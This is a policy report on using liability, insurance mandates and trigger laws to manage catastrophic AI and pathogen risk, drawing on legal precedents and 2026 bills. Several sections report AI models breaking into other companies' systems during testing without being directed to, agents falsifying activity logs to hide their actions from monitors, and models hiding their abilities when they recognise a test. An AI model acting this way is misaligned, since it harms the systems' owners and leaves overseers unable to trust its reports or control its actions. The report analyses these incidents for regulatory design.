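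Near-miss damages do make one part of the estimate easier, as pathogen research shows. Much of the gap between Fouchier's estimate and Lipsitch and Inglesby's comes from how often they expect workers to become infected. Once a worker has been infected, a jury needs to estimate only the chance that the infection spreads around the world and the number of people it would kill. On those two quantities, the combined difference is a factor of 20,000, compared with 40 million for the full estimates. With a 5% chance of a pandemic that killed 17 million people, the award for one infection would be $8.5 trillion. Under Fouchier's assumptions about spread, it would be $425 million, still more than most laboratories could pay.

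Weil told Filan that he would welcome similar liability for private laboratories doing gain-of-function research, where safety regulations did not override it. He said that if the cost of insurance stopped a project, that would suggest the project's value did not justify the risk.

### Punitive damages under US law

American courts generally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted maliciously or recklessly, which a careful developer would rarely do. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes making these damages available without malice or recklessness and sending part of the money to an AI safety fund. Hanson also wants much of the extra money to go to a broader group than the victims. This seems sensible, since a trial participant who received $20 million for a $100,000 injury might be glad the accident happened.

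State courts could drop the malice requirement, but Weil thinks this is unlikely, partly because they could not easily do it for AI alone. Courts have not followed Polinsky and Shavell's advice, and many lawyers see punitive damages as a way to express disapproval. There is also no precedent for basing an award on a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil therefore expects the change would need legislation, although legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. He is somewhat more hopeful about AI, because politicians considering a ban or a pause might see liability as the milder option.

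A statute would also have to specify how to value a death. In almost every US state, damages for a death do not include the value of life to the person who died. Applied literally, this rule would make the damages for a quick and painless extinction zero, since there would be no medical bills or bereaved relatives. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would apply the rule so literally, but he would still change it.

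The Constitution is a harder obstacle because a state legislature can't change it. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The award in Weil's clinical trial is 200 times the compensation. If courts capped punitive damages at nine times the $50 million of ordinary damage in the earlier example, the developer would owe $450 million in punitive damages once in 1,000 years. That averages $450,000 a year for a risk worth $100 million a year.

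Some precedents are more favourable. In *TXO v Alliance Resources* (1993), the court upheld an award of 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But in *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit, and that would include nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would harm. Weil argues that a statute passed in advance would give developers fair warning, which is one of the court's concerns. A warning would not remove the objection in *Williams*, but a legislature might avoid it by having the state collect the money as a separate charge.

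## How trigger laws work and how they are drafted

Weil proposes requiring AI developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities. A legislature could enact this requirement as a trigger law, a statute whose duties begin only when a stated condition is met, before any model has those capabilities.

Under a trigger law, the rule binds nobody until a condition holds, and after that it binds everyone it covers. Almost every law is conditional in some sense. A speeding fine, for example, applies only to drivers who speed, but the speed limit itself is already in force.

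A sunset clause works in the opposite way to a trigger law, because the law starts in force and lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. When a law gives a regulator a power, the regulator decides whether to act, while under a pure trigger law the official decides only whether the condition holds. The payout trigger in an insurance policy or catastrophe bond releases money under a contract and doesn't change anyone's duties under a statute, although a drafter could use the same event to trigger both the payout and the law.

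Voluntary if-then commitments are the closest thing to trigger laws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each promised particular safeguards if a model gains particular capabilities. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company will make it hard for consumers to get that guidance. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany objects that these promises do not cover every developer, carry no penalties, and let companies decide privately what is safe enough.

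### Why Congress can make a law wait for an event

Congress passed a trigger law on 1 May 1810, the same day an earlier ban on imports from Britain and France expired, as Quimbee's *Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States* recounts. The two countries were at war with each other and interfering with American shipping. Under the new law, if the President proclaimed that one of them had stopped violating neutral trade, the ban could return against the other.

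The President proclaimed that France had stopped violating America's neutral trade, and the ban on British goods returned. In the *Brig Aurora* case (1813), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the President. It saw no reason why Congress could not revive a law "either expressly or conditionally".

Lawyers call trigger laws contingent legislation. *Field v. Clark* (1892) concerned a tariff law that let certain goods enter the United States duty-free but required the President to suspend the exemption if he found that the exporting country was treating American products unfairly. The Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had fixed the replacement duties in advance and left the President to decide only how long they lasted.

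A later tariff law let the President raise or lower each duty to match the difference between American and foreign production costs, instead of setting a fixed replacement duty. He could act only after an investigation by the Tariff Commission and within limits set by Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court also upheld this law in *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), ruling that Congress may delegate such decisions if it gives officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. An insurance requirement that rose with the measured danger of AI models could have the same structure.

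Congress can easily satisfy this test. According to the Constitution Annotated (2017), a legal commentary published by the US government, the court has struck down only two delegations to public bodies, both in 1935. In both cases, Congress had given the President no real standard to apply. Congress does not have to quantify how much hazard is too much. Trigger laws would probably survive even a stricter test. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wants one, accepted in a 2019 dissent that a rule made by Congress may depend on facts that the executive finds.

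The Constitution limits who can certify that a trigger law's condition holds. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not put an official it can remove in charge of carrying out a law, so the head of Congress's audit agency probably could not certify the condition. In 1983 the court ruled that one house of Congress may not cancel an executive decision by a vote, so Congress would have to pass another law to reverse a certification.

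### State laws that waited for a federal change

The best-known trigger laws are state abortion bans. From 1973, the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade* prevented states from enforcing such bans. Thirteen states passed laws that would take effect if the court overturned that decision, which it did in June 2022. Wallace-Wolf (2025), in *Law, the Rule of Law, and Trigger Laws*, limits the term to laws of this kind, which can take effect only once the Supreme Court permits their content. That definition is too narrow to cover trigger laws for AI, and it also excludes state laws that depend on federal funding for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

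| State law | Condition | Who declares it met | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana abortion ban | A Supreme Court decision reversing *Roe* | Nobody | Immediately |
| Texas abortion ban | A Supreme Court judgment overruling *Roe* | Nobody | 30 days later |
| Mississippi abortion ban | *Roe* overruled, and the ban likely to survive in court | The attorney general | 10 days after publication |
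| Missouri abortion ban | *Roe* overruled | The attorney general, the governor or the legislature | On notification |
| End of Illinois Medicaid expansion | Federal share of the cost below 90% | Nobody | Within about three months |

Small differences in wording affected when the bans took effect. The Supreme Court announced its abortion decision on 24 June 2022 but did not issue the formal judgment until 26 July. Texas had written "judgment" into its law, so its abortion ban took effect on 25 August, 30 days after the judgment. In North Dakota, a judge put the ban on hold because the attorney general had certified it before the judgment was issued.

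The Medicaid condition is simpler because it is a number in federal law. The federal government pays 90% of the cost of covering adults who joined under the 2010 health reform. Illinois would end their coverage if that share fell below 90%, and Arizona would do so below 80%. Congress debated a cut in 2025 but did not change the rate. A trigger law can affect the decision that would activate it, because members who favoured a cut would have known that it would end coverage in several states without a further vote.

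A trigger law for AI models is harder to draft than one that depends on a court ruling or a published rate, because someone will have to judge from evidence whether a model has become dangerous.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and other bills

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill numbered H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". One such incident is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

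The other covered incidents require no harm. The Secretary could also act if a system interfered with a shutdown, hid its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursued a goal that nobody had intended. The last condition is so broad that it might include an AI agent that ignored an instruction while doing ordinary office work.

Only part of the bill resembles a trigger law. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems whether or not anything went wrong, under rules due 90 days after enactment. After an incident, the Secretary "may" order action, so this part gives a regulator a power to use at its discretion. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The request would not suspend the order, and a company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

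The bill covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at current cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill might therefore not cover a start-up's first model in the year of its release, and it would never cover a model that a company used only internally.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it, the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began in a structured test, which the bill excludes, and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The Secretary could argue that it no longer counted as a test once the model broke into another company, but the model would still have been unreleased.

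In late November 2026 the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted a vote before the current Congress ended. In September, Senator John Kennedy was planning his own kill-switch bill, but neither it nor two other AI bills had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

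Anthropic has drafted a bill with a higher threshold. The government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The decision would also need a judge's approval (Newsradio 600 KOGO, *Anthropic Proposes AI Safety Bill With Strict Death Threshold*, 2026). Because the threshold covers expected harm, officials could act before anyone died, but they would have to persuade a judge that their prediction was right.

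Two state laws on frontier AI already use similar numbers to define which incidents developers must report. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a briefing for UK politicians, lists them and notes that neither law provides a way to halt a model that is causing harm.

| Law or proposal | Threshold for harm | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 deaths or $100 million | Homeland Security may order a slowdown or shutdown |
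| California's SB 53 | 50 deaths or $1 billion | The developer must report within 15 days |
| Anthropic's draft | A threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion | The government may block the model, with a judge's approval |
| New York's RAISE Act | 100 deaths or $1 billion | The developer must report within 72 hours |

### Choosing the condition

Computing power is the easiest condition to measure, and a developer can calculate it before training begins. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better methods let smaller models do what only large ones could do before. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* warns that only a new statute can extend the law to a dangerous model built below the American thresholds.

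The AI Kill Switch Act would reduce this problem by having the Secretary update its definitions every year. But the Act measures computing power by its price. If the price halved, a company could use twice as much before the law applied, which seems to be the wrong direction for the threshold to move.

**A capability trigger** is tied more closely to the danger. A statute might apply once an AI model can break into a well-defended network without human help. For pathogens, the trigger might be an experimental result, such as an altered flu virus spreading through the air between mammals.

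Such a condition requires tests that experts trust. An essay in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued during the 2024 debate over a California bill that nobody yet knew enough about which capabilities to look for or how to test for them. It suggested that governments require companies to write and keep if-then commitments, without dictating their content. This advice has become less persuasive for hacking after the incidents of 2026, because legislators can now describe the capability by pointing to what models have done.

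**Harm already done** is the hardest condition to dispute, but a law triggered by it takes effect too late to protect the first victims. Such a law is useless if the catastrophe leaves no government to apply it. Setting a low threshold for harm, or counting near misses, makes the condition more useful.

**Another government's act** is public and easy to confirm. The 1810 law depended on what France and Britain did, and the Medicaid laws depend on Congress. An American AI law could take effect once China and the European Union adopt similar rules, which would address the concern that strict rules at home only help competitors abroad. However, each government might wait for the others to act first.

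### Certification, delay and reversal

Whoever decides whether an AI model meets the condition must have enough expertise to judge, and should not lose money or votes by saying that it does. Missouri let any one of three parties make the decision, so no single official could block the law by doing nothing. Congress could similarly name several agencies, but it probably could not copy Missouri's third option and make the declaration itself through a resolution that the President never signed.

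The drafter must also decide whether the duty begins automatically once the trigger is met. An automatic duty is more predictable, while discretion lets an official ignore a false alarm. The Supreme Court has treated automatic duties as constitutionally safer. When it struck down the presidential line-item veto in 1998, it distinguished the tariff law in *Field v. Clark* partly because that law required the President to act once he found the facts. A statute could make the duty automatic but let an official suspend it for, say, 30 days with published reasons.

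The right delay between the trigger and the law taking effect depends on what the law requires people to do. A company can't buy billions of dollars of insurance in ten days, but an order to shut down a system that is attacking a power grid should not wait ten days.

The consequence should also be proportionate to the condition. Wallace-Wolf imagines a state law that would end all welfare benefits if the Supreme Court overruled some unrelated precedent. Such a law threatens the state's own citizens to pressure the judges with concerns that have nothing to do with the case. Similarly, officials who knew that certifying one model would shut down the whole AI industry might find reasons not to certify it.

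Finally, the danger may pass, perhaps because someone finds a reliable safeguard. The legislature may be slow to repeal the law, so the statute can let the certifier withdraw its finding, or make the duty lapse after a few years unless the certifier renews it. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an emergency order.

### Thresholds and sliding scales

A threshold treats a model that barely meets the condition the same as one that is far more dangerous. With a sliding scale, the duty increases with the danger. Skladany would use sliding scales widely. For example, taxes on the wealthy could rise automatically with income inequality, and access to AI models for medical research could narrow as the models became more powerful. He does not give numbers for these scales, and choosing them would be much of the work of drafting the laws.

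Suppose the state charges AI developers for the risk of a $100 billion disaster. Under a threshold rule, a developer pays $100 million a year if its yearly chance of causing the disaster is at least 1 in 1,000, and nothing otherwise. On a sliding scale, it pays the expected harm.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm | Charge with a threshold | Charge on a sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|
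| 1 in 500 | $200 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,100 | $91 million | Nothing | $91 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | $50 million | Nothing | $50 million |

Under the threshold, a developer that reduces its risk of causing a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,100 saves $100 million a year, although the public gains only $9 million. It then has no reason to reduce the risk further. Under the sliding scale, the developer saves exactly as much as the public gains from each reduction.

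However, a scale requires an official to put a number on the risk, and every change in that number changes what somebody owes. The Tariff Commission could study what factories spent, but expert estimates of the risk from flu laboratories differ by a factor of 40 million, which is too far apart to set a scale. Experts might still agree on whether a particular experiment belongs in the more dangerous of two categories, so a few large steps are probably more workable than a smooth scale for AI and pathogens.

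### A clause that raises the required cover

A trigger law could put Weil's insurance requirement into effect in two steps. A simple version might read:

> 1. Every developer of a frontier model must hold $1 billion of liability cover for catastrophic harm.
> 2. An expert panel must publish tests of whether a model can disable critical infrastructure without expert human help. Within 30 days of receiving the results for any model, the panel must certify whether the model has this ability.
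> 3. From 90 days after the panel first certifies that a model has this ability, every developer of such a model must hold $20 billion of cover.
> 4. A developer without the required cover may not use the model or offer it to others.
> 5. Clause 3 lapses after five years unless the panel certifies that the danger remains.

A full statute would also have to define "frontier model", specify how the panel is appointed, and forbid insurers from excluding the catastrophes the law is meant to cover.

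If the panel received the results on 1 March and certified the model on 31 March, the developer would need the extra cover by 29 June. If the developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and the insurer's cost of capital was the same as in the earlier examples, the developer's premium would rise from $51 million to about $1.02 billion a year.

The larger policy would also give it a stronger reason to be careful, since halving the risk would save it $10 million a year in premiums instead of $500,000.

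The expected harm during the 90 days is about $25 million, and insurance would cover only 1% of the damage if the disaster happened. A shorter delay would reduce the expected harm but leave less time to find insurers. Trout thinks $20 billion is about the most cover any company could buy, so even 90 days may be too short. Insurers would at least know the required amount years ahead, and could agree in advance to provide the cover if the panel certified a model. If they refused, clause 4 would in effect ban the model. Weil would accept that result, but legislators should decide whether they would too before they vote for the clause.

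The same two steps could apply to other ways of charging for risk. Certification could move developers from negligence to strict liability, or start a state fee for each training run. Hanson's formula also raises what a developer owes as more warning signs appear, but the developer owes nothing under it unless an accident happens.

### Legislating before the danger appears

Skladany calls statutes of this kind adaptive AI laws. He wants legislators to write a decision tree, with each branch applying in a different future. One branch might raise unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich if AI destroys jobs, while another might improve sick leave and cut subsidies to companies if AI creates jobs. For catastrophic risks, he wants legislators to consider outright bans that take effect at a chosen point, such as a ban on AI systems that design new biological agents and use robots to make them.

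His first argument is that problems are easier to deal with early. The *Transformer* essay similarly argues that if legislators wait until a model crosses a dangerous line and then need another 24 months to pass a law, they may be too late. In pathogen research, the US funding pause of October 2014 came about two years after the H5N1 experiments were published. A trigger law based on airborne spread between mammals could have applied within weeks.

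Skladany also expects adaptive laws to be more predictable. Developers would know beforehand what each advance would cost them and could plan for it. He adds that legislators could always change the laws as the technology developed. These advantages conflict, because a developer gains little certainty from a rule it expects the next legislature to rewrite. Under a trigger law, the developer would still know what will happen if nobody acts, which is more than it knows now.

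A trigger law may also be easier to agree on. A legislator who thinks there is only a 1% chance that any model will ever meet the condition would expect the second step in the model clause to cost a developer about $10 million a year on average, instead of nearly $1 billion. A legislator who thinks the danger is close gets the protection, so the two can support the same law without agreeing on the risk. Developers might also accept a rule more readily before they know which of them it will affect first, though there are so few frontier developers that the leaders can probably guess.

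The state abortion laws show a more contentious reason to legislate early. Verdict's *When, If Ever, Should a Legislature Be Able to Enact a Law* (2019) explains that a legislature may want to use a majority while it has one, because it might lose the same fight later. Critics object that a law may be popular when it passes and unpopular when it takes effect. Wallace-Wolf replies that this can happen with any law, and that the legislators in office when it takes effect can repeal it. He also thinks that many of the states with abortion triggers would have passed the same bans in 2022 anyway. If so, the triggers mostly made those bans take effect sooner.

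Wallace-Wolf objects that trigger laws avoid the exchange of reasons that legislatures and courts owe each other. States wrote their abortion trigger bans before the Supreme Court had explained why it was overruling *Roe*, so the bans could not respond to its reasons. The objection matters less for AI, where the condition that triggers the law would usually be a fact about a model rather than a court's decision.

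His separate point about laws aimed at the far future applies better to AI. Legislators can reason properly only about conditions they know, so the reasoning behind such laws is weak. Courts and officials can renew the reasoning behind an old law as they apply it, but nobody applies a trigger law until its condition occurs. A 2022 statute that defined dangerous AI by model size, for example, might have missed the danger from smaller models that act as agents. This is a good reason to let an expert panel update the tests, and to have the whole law expire if the condition has not occurred within, say, ten years.

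Trigger laws can also become an excuse for delay. The *Transformer* essay suggests that some people who call for "evidence-based" AI policy just want to prevent regulation, and it challenges them to name the evidence that would change their minds. But a legislator could answer that challenge with a threshold of 10,000 deaths, take credit for a safety law, and probably never have to impose anything on anyone. Including a duty that starts immediately in the same statute, like the first $1 billion of cover in the model clause, makes this harder because developers would have to pay for some of their risk from the start.

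## Obstacles to enforcing trigger laws

A trigger law has no effect until someone decides that its condition has been met. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether the accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". If the NRC declared that it was, people suing over the accident would have more time to do so and would not have to prove negligence, though they would still have to show that the accident had caused their losses. More than a year later, on 16 April 1980, the NRC ruled that the accident did not qualify.

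### Officials who refuse or delay

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) explained that the law set two conditions: a substantial release of radiation beyond the site, and substantial damage to people or property there. Its regulations had set numerical thresholds for both since 1968. The threshold for radiation doses to people was in the tens of rems (a unit of radiation dose), but the highest dose anyone received was probably about 0.075 rem. Even an imaginary person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was strongest would have received no more than about a quarter of the threshold.

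The NRC never decided whether the damage was substantial. It said claims for lost business, lower property values and mental suffering would take years of litigation to measure. It also admitted that a worse accident could force a widespread evacuation while releasing little radiation, and its victims would not qualify either.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) seems to have applied the rule correctly, so the main fault was in the rule itself. Joining its two conditions with "or" would have helped, as would measuring damage by the claims insurers had already paid for the evacuation. The NRC promised to re-examine its criteria, but in 2000 its staff recommended dropping the proposed changes. The campaign group Public Citizen asked for a different ruling and was refused after 21 years, according to its *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000).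 Nobody could challenge the 1980 ruling in court because Congress had barred judicial review to speed up compensation.

Officials can also avoid making a decision. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the federal government reimburses insurers for part of their losses from an attack, but only if the Treasury Secretary certifies it as terrorism. As of October 2026, the Treasury had never certified an attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026).

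The best-known case is the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013. Seventeen months later, the Treasury still said that the Secretary "has not determined" whether it was an act of terrorism under the law (Insurance Journal, 2014). Nobody outside the Treasury knew whether the attack had fallen short of the $5 million minimum loss or had failed the law's test of intent (Claims Journal, 2023). Most of the insurers interviewed by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, feared that if the Treasury stayed silent after another attack, they would not know whether to pay claims.

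Certifying the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism might have cost the government nothing, because insurers could receive federal money only if that year's terrorism losses exceeded $100 million. The lack of certification therefore does not prove that the Treasury was reluctant to pay, but policyholders still needed to know whether the attack would be certified.

Risk managers asked for a deadline of 60 to 90 days, according to Insurance Journal (2015). A bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 2026 would require the Treasury to give notice during the process, but the version that the Senate passed in September would not. A deadline achieves little if an official can simply miss it. It would be better for the law to take effect at the deadline unless the official publishes reasons for objecting.

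Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a company can ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider a shutdown order. If the Secretary does not respond within five days, the request counts as refused. However, the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to decide whether an incident has occurred, so a failure to decide would protect the company.

### Formulas that miss the disaster

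Another remedy is to have an independent body apply a fixed formula. The World Bank tried this with its pandemic bonds, a kind of catastrophe bond meant to send money quickly to poor countries. In July 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of similar cover with reinsurers. AIR Worldwide, a company that models disasters, would determine when an outbreak met the conditions for payment.

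For Ebola, the bonds paid out only if at least 20 people died in each of at least two countries. After that, 250 total deaths would release $45 million, 750 deaths another $45 million, and 2,500 deaths the last $60 million. A year after an outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, it had killed more than 1,800 people there but only two in neighbouring Uganda, Strohecker reported for Reuters, so the bonds paid nothing. Without the second-country requirement, the death toll would have been high enough to release $90 million, although the outbreak also had to be growing fast enough.

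The conditions for a coronavirus were even more complicated:

- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the World Bank
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- exponential growth in the borrowing countries

Covid-19 first met the growth condition of the World Bank's pandemic bonds on 31 March 2020. AIR needed two weeks of data to establish this and reported on 16 April, five weeks after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. By then almost 150,000 people had died (Alloway 2020, *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped*). The bonds paid $195.84 million to 64 countries, and the last of the money arrived by the end of September.

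The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) reports that the world's poorest countries had only 0.62% of reported cases when the bonds paid, so the money arguably came early for them. Those countries could have used it to prepare, but the rules did not allow that. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, and the countries they wanted to help received nearly twice as much, but only because a rare pandemic occurred during the bonds' three-year term.

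The strict conditions resulted partly from negotiation. According to GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued that attracting investors meant making a payment less likely. AI developers who help write a trigger law would have the same interest in strict conditions.

The obvious remedy is to list several conditions, any one of which is enough. For Ebola, the contract could have required either deaths in two countries or a much larger number of deaths in one. Giving officials some discretion as a backup also helps. The World Bank had a separate cash fund that a committee could use when the formula did not trigger a payment, and the Bank spent $61.4 million from this fund on Ebola in Congo in 2018 and 2019.

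The AI Frontiers proposal for AI catastrophe bonds would split payment into two stages. After a measurable event, the money would go into escrow with a third party, and a court would later decide whether to release it. A trigger law could similarly impose a temporary duty at once and make it permanent only after a fuller investigation.

Drafters can also test a formula on past events before adopting it. In 2017, Clare Wenham of the London School of Economics found that only two of 60 past outbreaks would have triggered the pandemic bonds, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in Covid 19 response* (2020).

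### Testing AI laws on the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had entered other companies' systems during training or testing, without anyone directing them to. Several laws and bills on dangerous AI already existed, so the incidents provide a similar test.

Officials have given a clear answer on only one of these laws, California's SB 53, and it did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a state homeland security official, told legislators on 10 August that OpenAI's incident had not met the reporting threshold and that the companies had disclosed the incidents voluntarily, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. The law covers some events short of a catastrophe, such as an injury caused by a model's escape, or deception by a model that makes a catastrophe more likely. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that these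 events count only if they happen outside an evaluation.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is less certain than Snow and calls the answer "far from clear" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The table includes three proposals not yet described in this report. SB 1047 was a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress that would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI's amendment would extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing.

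| Law or proposal | Would the incidents have triggered it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, according to state officials | Nobody was hurt, and the models were under evaluation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Unclear | An escape counts only if it increases the risk of 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | It excludes structured testing and perhaps unreleased models |
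| Anthropic's draft | Only if a judge agreed | The government must show a threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| FRONTIER Act | Perhaps | Three of its four conditions require no harm |
| SB 1047 | Yes, according to its author | It offered several ways to trigger state action |
| OpenAI's amendment | Probably | It covers models in testing that get past another company's security |

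Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said that it would have covered the OpenAI incident, but he was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in saying so. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill requires reports of many harmless incidents but would let the government act only on large ones.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not have applied to the OpenAI incident even if it had required fewer deaths, because it excludes tests. The incident fits another of the Act's conditions, concealment from a monitor, well, because outside investigators found that the agents had falsified some of their activity logs. Some exclusion for tests is necessary, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and a successful test should not shut down a model. The best remedy would be to end the exclusion as soon as a model affects someone who did not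 agree to take part.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before asking California to strengthen it. OpenAI wrote its amendment after the incidents, so the amendment fits them. It would require developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose confidential information, so it might not cover an agent that shut down a water plant without exposing any confidential information. A structure that fits the last event may miss the next one, a danger Michael Bennett of the World Bank also saw in redesigning the pandemic bonds after Ebola.

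### Outdated thresholds and unreliable tests

A threshold based on computing power becomes outdated as training methods improve. The Future of Life Institute's model bill sets its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose a dangerous ability first requires that many operations, and better methods halve the requirement every year. After three years, a developer could produce the same ability with an eighth of the computing power, and the law would not apply. A developer could also deliberately stop training just below the threshold.

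The European Union can update its threshold more easily than the American states can, according to *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*. California considered a more flexible system, but Wiener told legislators that an amended version of SB 53 removed the attorney general's power to issue regulations and instead had the Department of Technology recommend changes each year, according to another CalMatters transcript. Those changes take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

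One remedy is to lower the threshold automatically each year unless an agency explains why it should stay the same. The law could also use computing power only to decide which models to test, and base the developer's obligations on the results. A low threshold would then cost the developer of a harmless model little more than the price of a test.

The tests can also miss dangerous abilities. Recent models have shown signs of recognising when they are being tested, and a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. A developer could also train a model to fail a published test without removing the dangerous ability. The AI Kill Switch Act would not help much with this because it excludes tests, so hiding an ability from an official examiner would not count as an incident.

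Examiners could keep their tests secret, change them often, and compare the results with what the model does in ordinary use. They could also train a copy of the model to perform as well as possible. If the results were still inconclusive, the law could treat the model as dangerous until the developer provided better evidence. This rule would sometimes burden developers of safe models, so it would be better suited to triggering a duty to buy insurance than a permanent ban.

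### Evidence that stays inside the company

Examiners and officials also depend on developers for information. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May 2026, according to Mission Local, but let outside investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to assess the company's security failures or how well it had responded. Reuters later linked OpenAI to another incident in May that the company had not disclosed. Ziosi (2026) concludes in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

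A trigger law can make concealment more profitable. Under the model clause in the previous section, certifying an AI model as dangerous would raise its developer's premium by nearly $1 billion a year. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so even a developer that was certain to be caught might save money by hiding the evidence.

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a fine of up to $2 million for each day that a company failed to report an incident. That is a much stronger deterrent, but the fine is still less than the $2.7 million a day that the developer in the example would save on its premium. Fines should exceed what a company gains by staying silent. They should also be lower for a company that reports its own failure, which the bill already tells officials to consider.

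Employees often know about problems before outsiders do. California protects some of them from retaliation, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number who qualify. New York's law has no such protection, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Protection may not be enough for someone whose career and company shares are at stake, so a legislature could pay whistleblowers part of the fine. With a 20% share, an employee would receive at most $200,000 from a $1 million fine. If the fine were $2 million for each day a company concealed an incident, the employee would receive $40 million after 100 days of concealment. Paying only when an investigation confirms the report would discourage false accusations. Regular outside audits would also help, since they do not depend on an employee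 coming forward.

### Repeal before the law takes effect

A legislature cannot bind its successors, so a later one can repeal a trigger law before its condition is met. Companies have the most reason to lobby for repeal when the condition is close to being met, because by then they know which of them will have to pay.

California weakened its AI rules before they became law. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight of the state's members of Congress called the risks "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Newsom, and he vetoed the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53, the bill that became law, left out both requirements and that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it further.

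A legislature can also weaken a law before its first use, as Congress did with the terrorism insurance law. Congress let the programme expire for 12 days before renewing it in January 2015. The renewal gradually raised the annual losses needed for federal payments from $100 million to $200 million. The House bill of 2026 would raise the minimum loss for certifying an attack from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029.

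Congress designed the programme to last three years, yet it has survived for more than two decades. Insurers and their customers benefit from it even in years without an attack, so they have a reason to defend it. The future victims of an AI disaster do not know who they are, so they cannot lobby for a trigger law. If a statute also required some insurance immediately, insurers and safety evaluators would earn money from it and want to keep it. They might defend it even if it did not work, so the legislature would still need to review its results.

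Passing similar laws in several places offers some protection against repeal. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. If one state repealed its law, the other two would remain in force. But Congress could override all three at once, so a federal statute would need a clause preserving stronger state laws.

Voluntary commitments are even easier to abandon. Anthropic had promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. It argued that the world might become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision.

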